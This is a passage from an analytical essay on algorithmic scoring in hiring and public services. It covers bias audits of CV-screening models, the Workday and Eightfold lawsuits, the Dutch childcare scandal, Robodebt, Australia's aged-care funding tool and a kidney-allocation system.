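This argument depends on what counts as arbitrary. Ten hospitals that reject an unlicensed nurse have an excellent reason, and randomness would only make their decisions worse. The argument is strongest near the cut-off, where the difference in score between the 50th and 51st applicants is too small to mean anything. Choosing by lot among applicants the model can't reliably distinguish would do each employer little harm and would stop the same people from being rejected every time.

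Independent decisions are not always fairer, however. Fish, Sen and Ziani (2025), in *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions*, model a university where a central committee admits some PhD applicants on their test scores. Each professor may then read further applications in search of students who suit the lab. A professor values an applicant at

t = αf + (1 − α)s,

where s is the applicant's ability, f is how well they fit the lab, and α is how much the professor cares about fit. The professor sees only a noisy estimate of t, and reading each file has a cost c. If the pool is large enough, reading more files is worthwhile only when

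(σ_t² / σ_est) × 1/√(2π) > c,

where σ_t is the spread of the applicants' true values and σ_est is the spread of the professor's estimates.

The factor 1/√(2π) is about 0.40. If σ_t is 1 and the professor can judge applicants perfectly, σ_est is also 1 and reading a file can be worth at most 0.40. If the noise is as large as the real differences between applicants, σ_est rises to √2 and the limit falls to about 0.28. If the effort of reading a file counts as 0.35, the professor would read applications from the pool they can judge perfectly and ignore the noisier pool, even though the applicants are equally good. A recruiter deciding whether to open a 51st file faces a similar choice.

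Fish and colleagues conclude that people from groups that professors know less about, such as graduates of unfamiliar universities, can suffer badly when each professor decides alone. A central committee could correct for this. Their model weakens the assumption that ten recruiters would give an applicant ten independent chances, because the recruiters may all pass over the same unfamiliar applicants. It isn't evidence about a vendor serving thousands of employers, because the committee in the model serves only one university.

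### How similar real systems are

Evidence on real models falls between the two extremes in the ten-employer example. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An employer that switches vendors may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects, and the problem may get worse as models improve.

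Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for recognising speech, images and text, and found that some people received wrong results from every available system. Improving individual models rarely reduced the number of these failures. The study did not cover hiring systems, but an applicant whom every screening tool assesses wrongly would be in the same position.

Employers that share a vendor do not necessarily share a ranking, though. Workday says that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. Bot Mutiny reports that the people suing Workday had applied to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Among ten employers typical of this group, about two would use such a feature. Even if those two had identical rankings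 and cut-offs, the share of applicants rejected everywhere in the earlier example would rise only from 2.8 to 4 per cent. Widespread use of one company's software is therefore weak evidence of correlated rejection unless we also know which features employers use and how.

### What audits have found

Researchers usually test screening models for bias by changing only the name on a CV. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this with three language models of a kind used to match documents in search, using more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and female-associated names in 11.1 per cent. A reviewer may not correct such a bias, since recruiters largely adopted a simulated AI's racial preferences in the experiment Wilson later led.

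In a larger audit, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, to score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. These differences would have changed a candidate's chance of selection by roughly one to three percentage points. Both audits found Black men at a disadvantage, but their results for women differed. Both used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures don't describe what an employer would buy today. The audits do show that testing one model can't replace testing another.

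Even an audit of the right model can miss bias. Sellers cites Stanford University research that found a tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The software passes 60 White and 30 Black applicants for the first job, and 30 White and 60 Black applicants for the second. In total, 90 of the 200 applications from each group pass, so an audit of the totals would show no disparity, even though the software favored White applicants for the first job and Black applicants for the second.

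Models may also favour applicants who use AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote to equally good ones written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing reduced the bias by more than half. Applicants can't normally find out which model an employer uses, but it becomes easier to guess as more employers choose the same one.

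### Interviewing everyone

The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring concerns interviewing applicants rather than ranking them. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

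Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers than those interviewed by recruiters. They were 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to still be working there after 30 days. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent picked the AI. Transcripts showed that the AI drew out more information relevant to the job. Recruiters gave the AI's interviewees higher marks for the interview, but relied more on standardised test results when deciding whom to offer a job.

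The extra offers apparently did not lead to more early departures, although 30 days is a short time to judge a hire. The experiment covered entry-level jobs with many vacancies, and its results may not apply to a senior job with a single vacancy. It also does not show whether software should reject people, because the AI gathered evidence and a person made each decision.

That division of labour could reduce rejection by position. In the earlier example, the recruiter left 950 applications unread because a recruiter's time is expensive, but an AI can interview all 1,000 applicants. If the recruiter then reads only the 50 transcripts that another model ranks highest, though, the other 950 applicants will be no better off and will have spent half an hour on an interview.

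### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017, he says, he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. One vacancy at Hewlett Packard closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

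In 2023, Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His surviving claims concern disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The federal laws he relies on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Lin dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, then filed a brief that, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), supported the idea that an AI vendor could be directly liable.

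In July 2024, Lin let the case proceed. She held in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and had not shown that Workday finds workers for employers. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, so Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if they had handed it the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants.

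Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and exclude those over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. It made no difference to Lin that software performed the task, because the laws do not distinguish between delegating it to a person and to a machine.

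Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know that it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that it seemed nobody would be liable if agents could not be.

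Lin dismissed some of Mobley's claims. She rejected those of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She also dismissed a claim under California law that Workday had aided discrimination by its customers, though she allowed him to try again.

### What counts as a refused recommendation

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective. At this stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, and the ruling meant only that eligible people would be notified and could opt in. Workday objected that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, so the collective had no members.

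Lin answered by defining when software has denied someone a recommendation. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result must not have been a recommendation to hire, and either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. Someone with a "low" match could therefore qualify even if a recruiter made the final decision. Lin left the parties to work out whether a "fair" or "good" match would also count. For the same reason as in the spreadsheet example, people were not eligible if the software had screened them only by criteria the employer had chosen.

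The step at which an applicant is screened out therefore matters legally. An applicant who fails an employer's knockout question falls outside the group, while one whom Workday's model ranked too low to reach a recruiter may belong to it, even though both may receive the same message.

Lin also held that the group had enough in common even though some employers relied on the recommendations more than others. The alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms, and applicants did not need to show that they would otherwise have got the job. On Lin's account, a biased score could disadvantage older applicants even if recruiters often ignored it. A quasi-institutional decision is harder to establish than this harm, because it must also pass the tests of routine and burden.

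Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. That figure includes all rejections made on the platform, even those by recruiters who had none of the disputed features. Some reports have wrongly treated it as a measure of the AI's reach.

### The 2026 rulings

The case now has four named plaintiffs, and their claims now include sex discrimination. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims over age. But she found too little connecting the plaintiffs' state-law claims to California, and gave them a chance to add facts. She also dismissed a disability claim by Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, for the time being, because the complaint didn't explain how the software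 could have detected either condition.

The plaintiffs revised their complaint, and on 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of it to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she accepted the state-law claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. She held that under state law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that a customer broke the law. Hughes's claim also survived. It now alleges that the tools can detect indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery.

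Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff. Both rulings were procedural, as she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add the claim or the theory.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which would let them sue on behalf of applicants who have not joined the case. They argued that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because of their cost and complexity, according to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) notes that those people could still sue individually if Workday succeeds.

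Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Every ruling so far has concerned which claims may go forward and who may join them. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether the company acted as its customers' agent.

### "Our customers maintain full control"

Workday denies the allegations and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In its November filing, it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says its technology considers job qualifications and not protected traits, and that it tests its products for bias. It also argues that a court would have to examine each vacancy separately, because employers configure the tools differently and their recruiters choose whom to reject.

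Some of the plaintiffs' evidence is less damaging to this position than it first appears. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. strongly suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it doesn't show whose criteria led to the rejection. A knockout question that the employer set could produce it just as easily as Workday's AI, and in that case the software would be more like the spreadsheet.

Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that the plaintiffs' experts found racial differences in rejection rates of more than 18 standard deviations, and differences between men and women of more than 15. These figures measure how unlikely a gap is to be due to chance, not how large it is. If software rejected 90 per cent of a million White applicants and 90.8 per cent of a million Black applicants, the gap would be about 19 standard deviations. With 10,000 people in each group, the gap would have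 to exceed 6 percentage points to reach 18 standard deviations. The figures also do not establish the cause. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age.

Workday's own comparison also has a weakness. Workday points out that the plaintiffs got rejections or no reply from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail with or without AI. If 1,000 people apply for each post, nearly all will be unsuccessful, so the experience of a few plaintiffs can't reveal a moderate bias. A better test would compare success rates for large numbers of similar applicants at employers with and without each feature.

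The claim that customers keep full control is true in the sense that an employer can switch a feature off or read every file. Whether recruiters used that control is a question of fact, and the answer probably differs between employers. Such differences help Workday resist a class action, but they are also a reason to doubt a general assurance that humans made the decisions.

### Scores as consumer reports

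Few applicants have sued over AI screening. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many don't know employers use it. This secrecy is the main complaint in a lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold AI.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a Californian state court on 20 January 2026. Kistler, who has nearly 20 years of experience in product management, applied for senior roles at PayPal but didn't get an interview. Bhaumik, a project manager, received an automatic rejection from Microsoft two days after applying. According to The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge*, they allege that Eightfold collected data about applicants from sources such as social media and internet activity, and used it to score their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. They say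 employers often discard low-scoring applications before a person looks at them.

The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970, and a similar California law. The federal law is best known for covering credit records, but it also covers reports that a company compiles about someone for an employer. If Eightfold's scores are such reports, applicants would be entitled to know about them and to dispute errors, and employers would have to certify that they follow the rules. Unlike Mobley, the plaintiffs would not need to prove that the scores disadvantage any group, because the company could break the law by secretly producing even accurate and unbiased scores.

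Eightfold disputes the allegations. A spokesperson quoted by Jacobs in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* said the company uses only information from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media. The denial matters legally because a company that only analyses the CV an applicant sent to an employer looks less like a credit bureau than one that gathers information from elsewhere.

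National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) identifies two further obstacles. The law exempts some information about a company's own dealings with a person, and it applies only to companies that assemble or evaluate information to supply reports to others. Eightfold may argue, much as Workday does, that it supplies software rather than reports. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that hiring scores from outside companies were probably consumer reports, but it withdrew this guidance under the Trump administration, so the court will have to interpret the law without it.

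## How a score allocates public resources

A job applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another, but someone who needs a care package, a housing place or a benefit usually has only one agency to turn to. That agency can often take money back as well as pay it out.

Public agencies use scores in three ways. To decide eligibility, an agency checks whether a person meets the conditions for a service, and in principle everyone who meets them receives it. To ration something scarce, it ranks people, so each person's result depends on who else has applied. To detect fraud or error, it selects people for investigation.

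Selecting someone for investigation already allocates resources, before any official decides the case. The person has to find old payslips and answer letters, and some agencies stop payments while a case is open. A family that relies on €900 a month goes without €4,500 if its payments stop for the five months an official takes to clear it. The agency can refund the money, but the family may already have lost its home.

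### Need or benefit

A ranking needs a principle as well as predictions. Suppose a city has three homeless households and one vacant place in transitional housing, which offers a stable home and support for an extended period. The two households that don't get the place will go to an emergency shelter. The table gives each household's chance of becoming homeless again within two years.

| Household | After the shelter | After transitional housing | Reduction |
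|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| C | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

Household A is the worst off, B would gain the most, and C would have the best outcome. A city that wants to prevent as many returns to homelessness as possible should choose B. One that believes the worst off have the strongest claim should choose A, even though A would benefit half as much as B. A more accurate model could correct the percentages, but the city would still have to decide which household ought to have the place.

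In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) tested whether seeing predictions changes the principle people apply. They trained a model on the records of 13,940 households that had used homelessness services in St. Louis, and analysed the answers of 458 American adults recruited online. In the final task, participants saw only the predicted risks for pairs of households, marked low, medium or high, and chose which household should get transitional housing. Of the 179 participants who received no instruction about the goal, 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted outcome, 67 consistently chose the more vulnerable one, and 18 followed neither principle.

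The researchers had randomly shown some participants outcome predictions earlier in the survey. Among people who consistently put either need or outcomes first, 65 per cent of those who had seen predictions chose outcomes, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not. The group that had not seen predictions contained only 35 people, but the difference is large. Seeing the predictions apparently persuaded many people to put outcomes first when they would otherwise have put need first.

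The same could happen in a housing office whose guidelines give priority to the most vulnerable. If its software displays each household's chance of success, caseworkers may gradually come to favour the households most likely to succeed, even though the guidelines have not changed. However, the experiment's participants were not caseworkers and had no guidelines to follow. The experiment also provides little evidence about people's willingness to help household B, because its three broad risk levels made it hard to distinguish the greatest gain from the best final outcome.

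The choice between allocating by need and allocating by outcome matters more when scores are more detailed. When Kube and colleagues drew pairs of real households and used the three broad levels, the two principles favoured different households only 1.5 per cent of the time. With exact probabilities and five households to choose from, the figure was 63.1 per cent.

### Strict rankings and reserved shares

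Once an agency has chosen its principle, it still has to decide how strictly to apply it. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two methods. Under a strict ranking, the agency serves the highest category first, then the next, until it runs out. People in the category where this happens each have a chance of

(places left) / (people in the category),

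and everyone below them has none. Under the other method, the agency reserves a fixed share of its places for each category. With B places, a category of n people that is entitled to a share w gives each of them a chance of wB/n, up to a maximum of 1.

Moon and Guha then ask how two groups whose members are spread across the categories, such as refugees and non-refugees, fare under each method. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of the other receive a place, the gap is 39 percentage points and the first group is 40 times as likely to be served. If a small budget increase then adds one point to each rate, the gap stays at 39 points but the ratio falls to about 20, a change that an official monitoring only the gap would miss.

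They prove that, under a strict ranking, this ratio can grow without limit as places become scarce. With reserved shares, it stays almost constant until one category has all the places it needs. These results assume that everyone within a category has the same chance, that the agency allocates places only once, and that it leaves a category's surplus places unused.

The effect was much smaller in their example, which used October 2024 data on people in shelters in a large North American city. If there were housing for 5 per cent of them and families ranked ahead of single adults, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of non-refugees would get housing, making refugees 26 per cent more likely to get it. Reserving 70 per cent of places for families and 30 per cent for single adults would halve this advantage to 13 per cent. A ratio as large as the 40 in the earlier example arises only if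 one group is almost absent from the top category.

Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for help experience the ratio and not the gap, but they did not ask anyone who was waiting. Reserved shares would also give about 140 of the example's 468 places to single adults while families were still waiting. That is a real loss to families if the city is right that they are more vulnerable, but it may be a sensible precaution if the categories are crude.

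### Better predictions or more places

An agency that misses many of the people it wants to help can improve its predictive model or expand the service. Juan Carlos Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) provides a way to compare these options. He, Unai Fischer-Abaigar and Christoph Kern applied it to programmes for the worst off in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025). In their basic model, an agency can assess a fixed share of the population and picks those with the worst predicted outcomes. Predictions and outcomes are both normally distributed, and the agency aims to find as many of the worst off as possible.

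An agency that wants to find the 1,000 worst-off people among 10,000, but can assess only 1,000, would find about 100 of them by choosing at random. With a model that explains 16 per cent of the variation in people's outcomes, it would find about 267, and with one that explains 25 per cent, about 324. If it kept the weaker model but assessed 1,500 people, it would find about 359. To find that many with only 1,000 assessments, it would need a model that explains about 31 per cent of the variation, nearly twice as much as the weaker model explains.

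Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that improving prediction helps most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Between those extremes, expanding the capacity to assess people often does more good. The right choice also depends on cost, because the agency must pay for 500 extra assessments every year but may pay for a better model only once. Identifying people helps them only if the agency can then offer them something useful.

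Predicting which individuals need help may add little to what officials already know. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and three colleagues studied nearly a decade of data from a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. It ranked pupils accurately by risk, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They also argue that the state could target help just as well using only information about schools and districts, because high-risk pupils are concentrated in the same places. This argument depends on large differences between schools, and individual predictions are more useful where pupils with good and bad prospects share classrooms.

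### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The effect of a ranking also depends on what the agency does to the people at the top. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The official who checked an application got no explanation of its score, and the authority could suspend the family's payments during the check.

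An official could in principle clear the family. But for years the authority and the courts applied a rule under which parents who could not document part of their childcare costs could lose the whole benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay the full €12,000. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

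The model was only one way investigators selected parents. They also pursued groups, such as parents who had used the same childminding agency, without needing a score for each parent. Removing nationality from the model would have made selection fairer, but the repayment rule would still have ruined families who had made honest mistakes.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used fixed arithmetic and no machine learning. It compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the tax office's record of their income over a longer period, often a year. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the scheme could spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and treat the difference as undeclared earnings.

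Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she has no work. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200, so she is entitled to the full A$7,800. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which reduces her entitlement to A$200 a fortnight. She then appears to owe A$5,200, although she reported her income correctly.

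Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* reports that Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, said in 2023 that the scheme had automated the entire cycle from data matching to debt notice. Many debts therefore had no reviewer who could have overridden them.

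In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not establish a debt by averaging alone. It later reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and refunded what people had paid. A federal judge put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. The scheme failed because the agency had no legal right to treat an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The computer had done the division correctly, and anyone who knew the benefit rules could have seen the flaw in the method.

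### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department has tried to avoid automated refusals. Its triage system sorts overseas applications for temporary resident visas by risk. The department says the system can approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases but cannot refuse anyone or recommend refusal. Officers assess the remaining applications and make the final decision in every case.

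The design protects applicants from one kind of error, but it still allocates officers' attention and applicants' time, because a person whose file looks less routine faces closer scrutiny and probably a longer wait. That person can miss a funeral or the start of a university term, even if the visa eventually arrives.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's published impact assessment of the system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment is a questionnaire whose weighted answers produce an impact level from I to IV. Das and colleagues found that it poorly captured the consequences of waiting. Despite the published documents, applicants didn't understand how the department reached its decisions, so they compared their cases with other people's and tried to work out the criteria together.

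Their theories could easily be wrong. The department also uses Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that summarizes applications for officers, and immigration lawyers have blamed it for generic refusals. An applicant who gets one can't tell whether the triage system, the summary or the officer's own judgement led to it. Reddit discussions show how applicants experience this uncertainty, but they can't establish which refusals the triage system influenced.

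### Australia's aged care tool

Canadian officers can depart from the software's recommendations, but staff in Australia's Support at Home programme, which helps older people stay out of nursing homes, cannot. Since November 2025, an assessor has usually visited the applicant at home and entered the findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then determines the applicant's level of funding, and another determines their priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so this case, like Robodebt, may not involve machine learning.

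The programme has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The article reports that experts estimated how much support people would need, given their assessment answers. No public evidence shows that anyone then checked whether the funding produced good results for people with different needs. The expert estimate is therefore a stand-in for need, as medical spending was in the US hospital programme.

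Staff can influence the result only through the information they enter. By law they cannot replace the tool's decision, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* notes that they still help draw up the support plan and approve some services, within the limits the result sets. An output that staff cannot override is more than a quasi-institutional decision, because it isn't formally advice. It resembles the bank software that Lee and colleagues called an arbiter, although a second official, the assessment delegate, must sign it.

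The government deliberately removed the power to override. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, says that a human always carries out the assessment and that only the application of the rules is automated. He argues that the rules must be the same for everyone. He also credits the new system with shorter waits. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), he says that the median wait for an assessment is now under a month, and that some people waited ten months under the old arrangements.

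Consistency is valuable because two assessors using their own judgement might give the same person different amounts of help. But the fixed rules also contain a judgement about how much help people with a given set of answers should get. They guarantee equal treatment only for people with the same answers, and some of those people will need different amounts of help, for instance because several illnesses interact. Rae accepts this but regards such people as outliers. He points out that only half a per cent of the 260,000 assessments between September and March, or about 1,300, led to a request for review.

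That is weak evidence that the other results were right. Older people often don't know why they received a particular level, and a review can take 90 days. The count also starts two months before the new programme did. Some requests concerned mistakes in the assessment itself, which Rae says the existing review can address. Cases are harder when the assessor recorded everything correctly but the rules still produced too little help.

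The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had run the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 as support for the tool, but those trials used earlier versions of it under earlier legislation. The department published information about the funding algorithm only on 6 October, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, the Ombudsman also concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules for the tool, and perhaps still did.

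The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Evidence of harm comes mainly from complaints and other inquiries. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. SBS News reported that John Wilson died in late April, three weeks before his funding arrived. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists the tool among several features of the programme that it says are speeding up people's decline and their entry into residential care or hospital. The others include co-payments and higher prices, and the submission does not separate the tool's effect from theirs.

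HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June, and that more than 6,400 had died while waiting for funding. More accurate classification could change the order of the queue, but a different algorithm might not have shortened it, because that requires providing more care. The government spent A$1.4 billion less than planned in the last financial year, so money was not the only constraint. Rae blames providers' limited capacity, while the senator who chaired the inquiry says that the system rations care.

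The government and its critics now agree that some results need correcting, but disagree about who should correct them. The Ombudsman wants assessment delegates to be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. In November, a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. The government prefers a narrower process for exceptional cases, which it expects to start in January 2027. Under the plan Rae described in July, a delegate who thinks the rules have produced a bad result for someone would refer the case to the head of the department. Until this process starts, staff have to sign results they believe are wrong. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

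### Disability insurance

A similar dispute has begun over Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support that is "reasonable and necessary". An earlier government proposed having contractors use an unpublished tool to match each person to one of 400 "personas" and base their budget on it. It dropped the proposal in 2021 after protests. In 2023 Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for the scheme, promised that automation would continue but would not replace manual approval. Software already generated a typical package from a person's age, disability and level of function, but an official had to sign the plan and could change it.

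Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament who has proposed general safeguards for automated decisions, says the government is now introducing tools to determine who is eligible for the disability insurance scheme and how much support they get. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she warns that the planned correction for aged care would do nothing to prevent the same problem in that scheme.

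Automating the scheme's age limit would be fairly harmless, because age can be checked from a date of birth. Whether a particular wheelchair or number of care hours is reasonable and necessary depends on the person's home, family and aims. Software can decide that only after someone has replaced the question with a rule about people in general. If the law then treated the software's output as the official judgement, disabled people could face the same problem as Support at Home applicants, who deal with an official who understands their circumstances but cannot act on them.

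### Deciding, deferring and deviating

An institution could also let software handle only cases where its recommendation is secure. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, an October 2026 proposal from researchers in Boston, applies this idea to donated kidneys. Hospitals in the United States discard nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors, often because a kidney deteriorates while a long sequence of patients and their doctors turn it down. Offering a kidney out of sequence may save it, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

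The researchers' system estimates the probability that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They used national records from 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to 2025, and tested the system on 21,574 kidneys that were not in its training data. They treated a needless diversion as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, so the earlier formula gives a cut-off of two-thirds.

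Two models built from readable rules each produce a range for the probability. A model recommends keeping the kidney in sequence if its whole range lies above two-thirds, and diverting the kidney if the whole range lies below. Otherwise it abstains. The system decides a case when both models agree or only one makes a recommendation, and defers when both abstain or they contradict each other. In practice a person could decide the deferred cases, but in the test a more complex model decided them. In the table, wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence carries a penalty of 1, and wrongly diverting one carries a penalty of 0.5.

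| Cases | Share of kidneys | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Decided, both models agree | 79.4% | 0.114 |
| Decided, only one model has a view | 14.2% | 0.267 to 0.287 |
| Deferred to the more complex model | 6.5% | 0.202 |

The system therefore decided 93.5 per cent of cases, but it did not defer the ones it handled worst. Decisions based on a single model had the worst results, and even the more complex model did worse on those kidneys than on the deferred ones. A narrow range shows that the model has a good estimate for kidneys of that type in general, but the outcome for any one kidney can still be uncertain. If 58 per cent of a certain type are accepted early, the system may divert them all without deferring any, although most would have been accepted. A hospital that wanted people to review the hardest cases should probably defer the single-model ones too.

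The system would have flagged for faster placement 70.1 per cent of the better-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded. The researchers project that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023. Some of those would still have gone unused, since the system doesn't identify where a diverted kidney should go. It would also have needlessly diverted about 17 per cent (some 2,400) of the test kidneys that patients accepted early. Earlier studies found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys out of sequence, so these diversions could affect fairness as well as efficiency.

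"Deviate" means departing from the recommendation based on historical data. An AI agent compared the system's 113 rules with medical literature that it had selected. It proposed keeping 62 rules and referring 43 to doctors. The other eight would divert kidneys, and the agent suggested considering whether to keep them in sequence instead. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. For these, the agent relied on recent studies suggesting that such kidneys can work well after transplantation.

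The system predicts whether someone will accept a kidney, not how well the kidney will work. If surgeons keep refusing kidneys from donors with acute kidney injury, offering those kidneys in the usual order could lead hospitals to discard more good organs. The medical evidence is a reason to persuade surgeons to accept these kidneys before changing the rule.

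## How the law decides whether a score is a decision

A dissatisfied patient, applicant or claimant can argue that the software decided the case, and the institution can reply that the software only advised. Courts sometimes have to settle who is right, because many legal rights exist only where there was a decision. Without one, a person may have no right to an explanation, and a tribunal may have no power to review what happened.

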